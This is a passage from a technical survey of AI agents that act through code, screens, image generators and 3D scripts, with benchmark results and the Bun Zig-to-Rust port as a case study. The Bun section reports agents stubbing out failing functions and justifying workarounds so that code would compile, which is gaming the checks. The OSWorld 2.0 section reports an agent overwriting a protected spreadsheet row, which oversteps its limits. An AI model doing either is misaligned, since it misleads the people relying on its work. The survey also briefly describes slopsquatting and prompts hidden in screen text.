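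An agent can avoid some of this by requesting many edits in one turn, if its harness allows. However, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that models dropped calls altogether when a task needed too many at once. The limit for Claude Sonnet 5 was between 70 and 72 calls, well short of 200.

### PAL and CodeAct

Researchers first used generated programs to fix language models' arithmetic errors. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write the steps for solving a word problem as Python, then left the calculation to the interpreter. Their model was Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code (the coding agent of the same name came later). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when the same model wrote out its reasoning in prose.

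Gao and colleagues also made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The prose method fell to 23.1%, and PAL to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for the easy and hard versions of the question, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the interpretation of the problem. PAL's advantage is less robust on the original questions. With a majority vote over 40 answers each, PAL scored 80.4% and the prose method 78.0%.

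PAL ran each program once and did not return the result to the model. CodeAct, by Wang and colleagues, returned the output or error so that the model could write another program. They compared code with JSON and plain-text tool calls in 17 models, on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text, the next best format. It took 5.5 turns per task on average with code and 7.7 with text.

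The gain seems to come from combining tools in one action. In a separate test where each task needed only one call, the same GPT-4 model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Weak models also gained little. No open model solved more than 13.4% of the 82 tasks with code, and Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time, scored 31.7% with JSON and 20.7% with code.

### Scripts that call the agent's tools

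Since 2025, developers have increasingly combined the two approaches by turning an agent's tools into functions that its scripts can call. In an example from Anthropic, an agent must find which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. If the agent makes each tool call separately, more than 2,000 expense items enter its context. If it writes a script instead, the tools return the items to the script, which adds them up and prints only the two or three people over budget.

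Anthropic reports that this method cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, and raised scores on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, from 46.5% to 51.2%. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and it sells the product. It has also published a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that comes from a single example chosen to show the method at its best, in which the agent also reads only the tool descriptions it needs. The 37% reduction is a better guide to what builders should expect.

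Keeping data out of the context also hides it from the model. Anthropic's budget script adds up every expense item and compares the total with the travel limit, which is correct only if the tool returns nothing except travel costs. A model reading the items might notice a laptop among them, but it can't if it sees only the three names in the script's output. The script could also print a small sample of the data and a few totals along with the answer, although a sample can miss a rare problem.

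*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 standard tool-calling problems. According to a summary in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), calling tools through code matched or beat calling them through JSON for 11 of the models. Code's advantage grew with the number of calls that depended on one another, from none on short chains to 18.8 percentage points on chains of at least twelve calls. How well code worked depended more on the model's generation than on its developer.

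*Beyond Plain MCP*, from November 2026, helps explain why code suits some agents better than others. An agent that makes separate calls can read each result before using it, but an agent that writes a script has to know in advance what the result will look like. If the catalogue tool returns a field called `wattage` and the script tries to read `power`, the script fails. Telling the model the shape of each result changed the success rate by up to 40 points for some agents and made no difference for others. Builders who offer tools as functions should therefore describe what each function returns as well as what it accepts.

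Separate calls are still better for a single lookup, or when the model should consider each result before acting. They are also easier to control. Anthropic's system lets a developer choose which tools a script may call, so issuing refunds can remain a separate action that someone approves. Running generated code requires a sandbox with resource limits and monitoring. One comparison summarised in *Beyond Plain MCP* found that it saved tokens and time but increased the attack surface.

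### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what is probably the largest published example of the write-run-repair loop. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to release memory by hand, and as a result Bun kept leaking memory and crashing. The Rust compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it.

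In May 2026, he did it in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The process went roughly as follows:

- He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files.
- For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. None of the resulting code worked yet.
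- The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided them up and fixed them one part of the program at a time.
- The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, saved each failure to a file and repaired its cause, until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

The tests made this possible. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents used the results to decide what to work on next, and Sumner used them to decide when to stop, without relying on a model's opinion of its own work. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any.

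An earlier stage, in which the agents had to make the code compile, shows why Sumner needed to check. Some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that do nothing but that the compiler accepts. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing models to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

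After every test had passed, users and developers still found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, the Zig version had a function call inside an `assert`, where it always ran. The Rust version put the call inside `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users receive, so part of the development server broke for users but worked in the developers' debug builds. Sumner reports that all 19 regressions are now fixed, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

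The work used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens (92% of all input) and 690 million output tokens. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) independently checked one claim, that Claude Code now uses the Rust port. He searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found a version number that Bun had not yet released, which is consistent with the claim. This suggests that the port is in real use, but it is little evidence of how reliable the code will be over time.

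The job also suited agents unusually well because the old program defined the right behaviour in every case and a huge test suite already existed. An agent that writes a new program from a paragraph of instructions has no such reference program or test suite.

### Outdated interfaces and invented packages

A model learns how to use a library from code that existed when it was trained, and libraries change. For example, older programs add a row to a table in pandas, a Python package for data, by calling `append`. Version 2 removed that function, so a script that uses it stops with an error. The agent can usually fix this by reading the documentation for the installed version. A function that still exists but now behaves differently is harder to notice, because the script runs without an error and returns the wrong result.

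A model can also invent a function or a whole package because the name is a likely continuation of the text. For example, a script that needs to read lamp specifications might try to install a package called `lampspec`. If no such package exists, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and put malicious code in it, which is called slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs with whatever access the agent has.

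A new dependency is suspect if the user didn't ask for it and the project's documentation doesn't mention it, particularly if it was first published recently and has few users. A harness can block such dependencies by allowing only packages on an approved list and fixing their versions. This stops invented names but delays the agent whenever it needs something new, and it doesn't protect against an approved package that later becomes malicious. For invented functions, *Beyond Plain MCP* points to tools that compare generated code with a library's known interface before the code runs. These tools can check that a function exists, but not that it's the right one for the job.

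### Insecure code

Code can do everything the user asked and still be unsafe. Suppose the agent builds a search page for the lamp catalogue and creates each database query by joining the visitor's words to a command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM lamps WHERE name = '" + words + "'"
```

A test that searches for "Arc desk lamp" passes, but a visitor can type text that closes the quotation mark and adds a command, which the database will then execute. This is SQL injection, a decades-old mistake that is common in public code and therefore in training data. Sending the visitor's text separately from the command prevents this, and every major database supports it.

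Ordinary tests rarely reveal such faults, because they use the inputs an honest user would type. Scanners can find well-known patterns like this one, but they are less useful when the fault depends on what the program is for, as when a page shows a customer's order to anyone who knows the order number.

A second model can help if it reviews the code without seeing the first model's reasoning. In the Bun port, the reviewing models received only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice, a fault that attackers can sometimes exploit. Two reviewers for every change were still not enough, and Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of automated security review after merging the port and dealt with the findings.

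### Tests that miss the requirement

A test checks only the part of a requirement that its author wrote into it. If the lamp company needs one-page sheets with the right wattage, and the only test looks for "9 W" in the text, a two-page sheet passes. The problem is worse when the agent writes both the program and its tests, because it can make the same mistake about the request in both. If it misreads the request and leaves tax out of the prices, its test will also expect prices without tax.

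One sign is tests that would still pass if the program were wrong. A builder can find them by breaking the program, for instance by changing the 9 to a 14, and checking whether a test fails. The builder can also check whether the agent changed any tests during the job, and why. The best protection is to write the tests from the request before the agent starts, and to keep some of them where the agent cannot read or edit them. This takes time and can still leave gaps, as with Bun, where 19 regressions got past more than a million checks.

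### More code than people can review

Programmers normally propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change is added to the main code. Agents greatly reduce the work of producing a pull request but not the work of reading one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

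Not all of that increase is due to AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, and most of the remaining gain came with months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

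Code review changed more clearly. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Two measures showed no drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures don't count faults that nobody has noticed yet, and a company that reads less of its code will probably notice fewer. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from adoption was about 12% and not statistically significant.

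Some evidence from open-source projects also points to thin review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI-related projects from 224 organisations, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a human review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. The rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

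An early sign of the problem is that the number of changes per reviewer rises while written comments become rarer. He et al. recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. Capping the number of agent-written changes awaiting review would also help, although the team would lose some of the agent's speed.

Code has to go through other steps besides review before people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions that developers publish for users, rose far less.

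Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI effort substitutes poorly for human effort. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If *A* grows to 2.8 times its starting level and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%, so further gains would have to come from the human side, such as faster ways to decide what to build and check that it works. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

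## Images: reading screens and producing pictures

An agent can use code to operate software that accepts commands or keeps its data in files. It has to work with images when a program does neither, or when the result, such as a page layout, is for people to look at.

### How an image becomes tokens

Most models that read images first cut them into square patches. A screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, cut into patches 32 pixels wide, gives a grid of 60 columns and 34 rows, or 2,040 patches. An encoder turns the pixels of patch *i* into a list of numbers *x*ᵢ and computes

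*z*ᵢ = *E* *x*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ

where *E* is a matrix learned in training and *p*ᵢ marks the patch's position. Further layers combine information across patches and convert the result into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. An image token of this sort has no entry in a vocabulary, unlike the token for "lamp". It stands for whatever the encoder kept from that part of the picture.

Shrinking a screenshot can lose small details. If the harness halves the width and height to save tokens, the grid shrinks to 510 patches, and a close button 16 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide and covers a sixteenth of one patch. An agent that misreads small print should therefore get a full-resolution crop of that area, because looking again at the same shrunken image adds no information.

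Screenshots also fill the context. A hundred of them at full size would take 204,000 tokens, so harnesses usually drop the older ones. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on six platforms, gave each agent the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. With this setup, an agent can no longer see an invoice total from ten screens earlier unless it saved the number. Losing copied information between applications was a common error in the test.

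### How an agent operates a screen

Suppose the lamp company keeps its accounts in an old program with no programming interface, and the agent has to enter an invoice. The steps are as follows:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context.
2. The model locates the "New invoice" button and outputs a click at, say, (412, 230), which gives the distances in pixels from the left and top edges.
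3. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. After a short wait, the harness takes a new screenshot.
5. The model checks whether a blank invoice has opened. If it has, the next action is to click a field and type. If not, the agent has to find out why.

Finding the right point on the screen is called grounding. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes tests in which a model is given a screenshot and an instruction and must point to the right place. One of them, ScreenSpot-Pro, uses high-resolution images of professional software. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 92.7% on it, against 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures, and the test measures single clicks, with no chance for the model to see the result and try again.

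Many programs also provide an accessibility tree, which lists their buttons and fields as text for screen readers. An agent can use it to choose a control by name. Shen and colleagues used screenshots alone in their main experiments because these trees can be incomplete or missing. Whether an agent reads a screenshot or a tree, text from the screen enters its context, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there.

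### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a guide, collect receipts from email and a bank's website, find an employee's details in an old report, react to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

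The lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, so every attempt starts from the same state. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them by inspecting the final state, and a language model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score. In the lab's experiments, the agents worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps.

The test produces two scores. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passes in each task, averaged over all tasks. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions allowed per step, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task, or around $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per task, or just under $200 per completed task.

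GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also easy for the agents on the paper's scale. The paper attributes most failures to lost constraints, missed messages and skipped checks rather than to an inability to click or write code.

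### Later scores and why they are hard to compare

Scores have risen a good deal since June. Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* in late November 2026, with 44.3% full completion. Snorkel AI helped build the test. The leaderboard also lists the model at the same effort setting with 31.4%, and does not explain the difference. Steel, a site that tracks benchmark results, says the lower figure is from Snorkel AI's own run. Other figures for Opus 5 come from OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's publications, some of which Vellum, a software vendor, reports on its blog.

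| Where the Opus 5 score appears | Setup | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Several actions per step, up to 500 steps | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI | Only the tasks that work offline, official settings | 70.2% | Not given |
| Steel, from Anthropic | Average of five runs, with Opus 4.8 as the grader | 70.6% | Not given |
| Vellum, from Anthropic | August 2026 version of the tasks | 75.4% | 39.6% |
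| Snorkel AI, upper entry | Several actions per step, difference unexplained | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The partial scores for this one model span more than nine points, a wider range than many of the gaps between competing models. A ranking that mixes these setups is therefore of little use. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra covers only the offline tasks. According to Steel, Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a run with modified tasks and grading.

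Even under identical conditions, a partial score doesn't show how often an agent finishes. An agent scores 50% if it completes half its tasks and does nothing on the others, or if it gets halfway through every task. In the June results, with several actions per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Full completion matters more to a company that needs its expense claims filed, while the partial score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change to the agent helped at all.

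Results are better on shorter tasks. In OS-Omni, where people needed about 200 seconds per task on average, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of tasks and people completed 77.3%. The model's success rate was 85.4% on Linux but only 41.7% on iPhone software, while people scored between 73% and 83% on every operating system. A good result on one operating system is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on another.

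### Clicking or code

When a suitable programming interface exists, using it is usually better than clicking. One call can create an invoice, and the reply shows whether it worked. Clicking is better when there is no such interface, or when the agent has to check what a customer would see, such as whether the "Buy" button in a web shop responds. Clicking can also be safer when only the program's forms enforce the rules. For example, the form in an accounting program may refuse a duplicate invoice number, but a script that writes directly to the database would bypass that check.

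OSWorld 2.0 gives examples of both kinds of mistake. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in another application. One run per model is too few to tell which approach is better overall. The agents that switched most often between the two approaches did worst, though they were also weaker models.

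A sensible harness lets an agent both operate the screen and run shell commands. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent with a set of tools for each on the same machine. The agent can read a folder of invoices with a script and use the mouse only for the accounting program.

### Clicks that miss

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can identify the right control and still fail by clicking slightly off target. Shrinking the screenshot magnifies the error. If the harness halves the image's width and height, a click 5 pixels off in the small version lands 10 pixels off on the real screen, which is enough to miss a 16-pixel button when the model aims at its centre.

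A click can also arrive too late. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up moves across a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. If a button moves at 50 pixels per second and the agent takes three seconds to respond, the click misses by 150 pixels, even if the agent located the button exactly.

A click may have missed if the new screenshot looks the same as the old one or the wrong thing has changed. The agent should check the screen again before it clicks again, because the first click may have worked slowly. In OS-Omni, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Keyboard shortcuts and accessibility trees avoid many position errors. The harness can also wait until two successive screenshots match before it prompts the model for an action. Waiting doesn't help if a pop-up never stops moving, so the agent needs a keyboard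 command or some other way to close it.

Agents can also fail to notice that they have finished, and their extra actions can undo correct work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents go wrong. Besides misplaced clicks, it reports runs in which Claude Opus 5 reached every subgoal and then continued with irrelevant actions, sometimes for more than 50 steps.

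### How image generators work

Two methods are common for producing pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software mixes a picture *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

As *t* increases, *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture gradually disappears. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the value of *t* and a caption, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the generator works backwards:

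1. It starts with pure noise.
2. The network predicts which part of the current image is noise, given the prompt.
3. The generator removes some of that noise.
4. It repeats the last two steps, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains.

At each step, many generators make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε_without + *w* · (ε_with − ε_without)

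A higher guidance weight *w* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. To save computation, most systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Many newer systems learn to predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, but they still refine the whole image over several steps.

The other method represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, like text. An encoder divides the picture into a grid and replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual codes. OpenAI's first DALL·E, from 2021, represented a picture as 1,024 such tokens drawn from a list of 8,192. A model trained on captions followed by image tokens can generate a picture the same way it generates a sentence. A decoder then converts the finished grid into pixels. OpenAI described the image generation it added to GPT-4o in March 2025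 as working token by token. Some systems combine the two methods.

A diffusion model can adjust the whole picture at every step, whereas a generator that works token by token usually can't revise earlier parts. Neither basic method includes a step that counts objects or checks spelling. Both are trained to produce pictures that resemble real ones with similar captions, and a shelf with four lamps closely resembles a shelf with three. Newer generators are much better at short lettering and small numbers of objects, and some products now plan the picture first or check it afterwards. An agent still has to check the result.

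### A separate generator or a single model

The first LLM-based agents that worked with pictures relied on other models to read and produce them. *Visual ChatGPT* (2023), from Microsoft, connected ChatGPT to 22 image models. ChatGPT couldn't see pictures at the time, so it handled them as file names and relied on text from the other models for information about their contents. *HuggingGPT* (2023) applied the idea more widely. ChatGPT divided a request into tasks, chose a model for each from descriptions on the Hugging Face website, ran the models and summarised the results. One example request, for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, required one model to extract the pose and another to draw from it.

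In both systems, anything the text left out was lost. If a captioning model returned "a lamp on a desk", ChatGPT could not detect that the lamp had the wrong base. Current models can inspect pictures directly, which removes much of this problem when an agent reads an image. The problem remains when the agent calls a separate image generator, which receives only the prompt and any reference pictures the agent sends. If the user said ten messages ago that the cable should be red and the agent leaves this out of the prompt, the cable will probably be another colour.

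A model that produces images itself can draw on the whole conversation and the earlier pictures, so it is well suited to a series of edits, such as "the same lamp, but switched on". If the agent instead calls a separate generator, the builder can replace that generator without changing the rest of the agent, fix its random seed to repeat a result, and read the exact prompt in the log when a picture comes out wrong. The generator may also have its own filters against sexual or deceptive images. For a single illustration with a complete specification, the choice between the two arrangements probably matters less than the quality of the model that produces the image.

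### One illustration, from specification to final picture

Suppose the lamp company wants a drawing for the cover of a care leaflet. The company specifies three desk lamps on a shelf with only the middle one lit, the brand name "ARC" on the shelf, flat colours, an empty upper third for the title, and a size of 1,800 × 1,200 pixels.

The agent first turns the specification into separate checks, then asks for four pictures and inspects each one. The most promising candidate might do as follows:

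| Requirement | How the agent checks it | First picture | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lamps | Marks and numbers each lamp in an enlarged copy | Four | Three |
| Only the middle lamp lit | Inspects a crop of each lamp | Yes | Yes |
| "ARC" on the shelf | Reads a crop of the lettering | "ARG" | "ARG" |
| Flat colours | Compares with a sample picture | Yes | No, the shelf now has wood grain |
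| Upper third empty | Inspects a crop of that area | Yes | Yes |
| 1,800 × 1,200 pixels | Reads the size with a program | Yes | Yes |

The agent asks the generator to remove the fourth lamp and leave everything else alone. The edit removes the lamp but also changes the shelf. The agent notices this only because it repeats every check, not just the one that failed. It goes back to the first picture and tries again with a mask, which marks the area that may change. A short script then copies every pixel outside the mask from the first picture into the new one, so the rest of the shelf can't change.

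The agent has the generator draw a blank shelf, then adds the lettering "ARC" with ordinary layout software, which spells it correctly every time. A script could also get the number of lamps right by placing three copies of one good lamp. The results look less natural when the lettering has to follow a curved surface or each lamp needs its own shadow.

The loop needs a limit, perhaps four rounds, because each repair can introduce a new fault. After the last round, the agent gives the user the best version so far, which isn't necessarily the latest, and lists the checks that version failed.

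The checks also limit how much a loop can achieve. Suppose that 30% of the generated pictures meet the whole specification, and that the agent accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If it keeps generating until it accepts a picture, the chance that the accepted picture is good is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

More rounds won't raise this figure, because they only make the agent more likely to accept a picture. If the agent accepted only 5% of the bad pictures, the figure would be 89%. The inspection therefore deserves at least as much attention as the prompt.

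### Whether revision loops help

Revising a picture takes extra computation, so a fair test compares it with using the same computation to make more pictures and choose the best. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) makes this comparison, using a model that reads images to criticise each picture and suggest the next edit. On prompts that combine many requirements, revision improved the share of pictures that met all of them by 16.9% compared with independent attempts. People had a modest preference for the revised pictures, choosing them 58.7% of the time.

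*Reflect-DiT* (2025) trained a diffusion model to make new pictures using its earlier ones and written criticism of them. With 20 pictures per prompt, it scored 0.81 on GenEval, a test that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The previous best score, 0.80, came from choosing among 2,048 pictures per prompt made by a larger model.

Both results suggest that specific criticism is more efficient than retrying without feedback when a prompt has several parts. They are weaker evidence about commercial illustration, because the tests mostly use requirements that a program or another model can check, and a critic can describe those clearly too. A requirement like "looks like our brand" is harder to turn into a correction, so a person picking from four candidates may be quicker than a loop of criticism and revision.

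### A subject that changes between edits

An image generator can change details of an object from one picture to the next if the prompt and reference images don't determine them. A lamp might have a round base on the cover of a leaflet and a square one inside, which a customer would notice. Small changes also accumulate when an agent repeatedly edits its own output, so the tenth version can differ visibly from the first even though no single step looked wrong.

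The agent can catch drift by comparing each version, feature by feature, with one approved picture instead of with the previous version. Sending that approved picture as a reference every time reduces the drift, and a mask prevents it outside the edited area. Neither helps much when the picture has to show the lamp from behind, because the reference doesn't show that side and the generator has to invent it. For a real product, a photograph or a 3D model is the better source.

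### Pictures as steps in reasoning

An agent can also use pictures to work something out. The simplest way is to crop or enlarge an image it already has, which shows more detail without inventing anything. It can also draw a new picture as an intermediate step, as a person might sketch a room before moving the furniture, but this is less certain to help.

*When Visualizing Is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) tested models on 546 problems that people would normally solve with a sketch. Giving the models correct intermediate pictures raised their scores by an average of 33.7% relative to their scores without them. This shows how much a good sketch could help, but the models didn't have to draw the pictures themselves.

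*MentisOculi* (2026) tested models that generate pictures while reasoning, using multi-step visual puzzles, and found that the pictures generally didn't improve the answers. Errors built up from one picture to the next, and the models often failed to benefit even from correct pictures. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) found that mixing generated pictures with text clearly helped on tasks that favour a visual simulation of the world, but gave no clear advantage on others.

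The evidence doesn't support having agents routinely generate pictures as they reason. It may be worth trying for spatial problems, with a comparison against the same model using text alone. When the numbers are available, drawing with code is safer. For example, a script can check whether three lamps fit on a 900 mm shelf by adding up their widths, then plot them to scale, whereas a generated sketch may show them fitting even if they don't.

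### Convincing pictures without measurements

A generated picture of a lamp can look like a photograph or a render without any object behind it. Even a real photograph doesn't give size by itself. In a simple camera, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* appears with height

*h* = *fH*/*Z*

where *f* depends on the lens. A 450 mm lamp at one metre therefore looks exactly as tall as a 900 mm lamp at two metres. With a photograph, someone can resolve this by placing a ruler beside the lamp. In a generated picture, the ruler is invented too, and its marks need not match the lamp or even one another. Two generated views of "the same" lamp may show different proportions, so measuring both doesn't help either.

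Any dimension that an agent reports from a generated picture is a warning sign, however precise it looks. If a picture needs dimensions, they should come from the catalogue, and a program should draw the lines and labels.

To model a part from a proper drawing, an agent must do more than read the dimensions correctly. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket in the engineering design program FreeCAD from a drawing that gave its measurements. They produced a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry. A glance at the screen would probably not reveal the error, but checking each dimension against the drawing could.

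## 3D modelling: producing geometry that can be used

A 3D model records the shape of an object, so software can measure the object, show it from any side or send the model to a machine that makes it. An agent can produce a model by calling a neural network that outputs a shape, or by writing a script that builds the shape in modelling software. Current language models can nearly always write a script that runs if allowed a retry or two. Getting the shape right is harder, because the result may look correct and still be the wrong size or have a part hanging in the air.

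### Meshes, CAD models and scripts

Most 3D models on screens are meshes. A mesh is a list of points and a list of the flat faces that join them. A cube, for example, has eight points and six faces. Flat faces can only approximate a curve. If a polygon with *n* sides stands in for a circle of radius *R*, it falls short of the circle by up to *R*(1 − cos(π/*n*)). For a 32-sided lamp base with a radius of 90 mm, the largest gap is 0.43 mm. Nobody would notice that on a web page, but it could matter if the base has to fit into a ring. With 128 sides, the gap shrinks to 0.03 mm. A mesh also doesn't record that the base is meant to be round, so making it 10 mm wider means moving the points.

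A parametric CAD (computer-aided design) model stores the operations and dimensions that define a part, such as a disc 180 mm across and 12 mm thick with a 10 mm hole through the centre. The part's curves are exact, and if someone changes the 180 to 190, the software recomputes the part. Building information models (BIM) similarly store each wall, door or pipe in a building as a separate object with a type and dimensions.

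In procedural modelling, a script can produce either a mesh or a CAD model, depending on the software. Much of the research on agents uses Blender, a free program that runs Python scripts and mainly produces meshes. The dimensions of these meshes are variables in the script, so a user who receives only the exported mesh loses the easiest way to change them.

### Generating a shape or writing a script

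Neural 3D generators learn from large collections of existing 3D models and turn a description or a picture into a new shape. Many use diffusion, as image generators do, but apply it to a compressed representation of a solid object.

Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, claim that scripts, unlike neural generators, give repeatable and precisely editable results. They tested only scripts, so the comparison below rests mainly on how the two methods work.

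| | Neural generator | Agent that writes a script |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually seconds to a few minutes | 23 to 200 seconds per script, on average, for the models in 3DCodeBench, plus any repairs |
| Editing | Difficult if the whole object is one mesh | Change a number and run the script again |
| Exact dimensions | Scaling can fix one dimension, but the others follow from the generated proportions | The script can set each dimension separately |
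| Organic forms | Usually the better choice | Difficult, since one realistic animal can take over 400 lines of code |

Whether geometry is usable often depends mainly on how easily it can be edited. Gao and Juluri (2026) point out in *From Idea to Co-Creation* that mainstream text-to-3D models produce a single mesh, whereas human modellers build an object from separate parts so that they can change one without disturbing the rest. If a customer wants the lamp with a taller stem, someone working from a script can change one number. With a generated mesh, they have to select the stem's points and stretch them, or generate the lamp again and accept whatever else changes.

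An agent can also use both. Gao and Juluri's system works with Blender through an MCP server that can also call neural generators and download ready-made models. For a picture of the lamp in a living room, an agent could script the lamp, download a sofa and generate the cat asleep on it.

### A table with one short leg

Suppose the agent has to build a square table 900 mm wide and 740 mm high. It starts with an empty Blender scene, where lengths are in metres, and writes this script:

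```python
import bpy

def box(name, size, centre):
    bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cube_add(size=1, location=centre)
    obj = bpy.context.object
    obj.name, obj.scale = name, size

box("top",   (0.90, 0.90, 0.04), (0, 0, 0.72))
box("leg_1", (0.06, 0.06, 0.70), ( 0.36,  0.36, 0.35))
box("leg_2", (0.06, 0.06, 0.70), ( 0.36, -0.36, 0.35))
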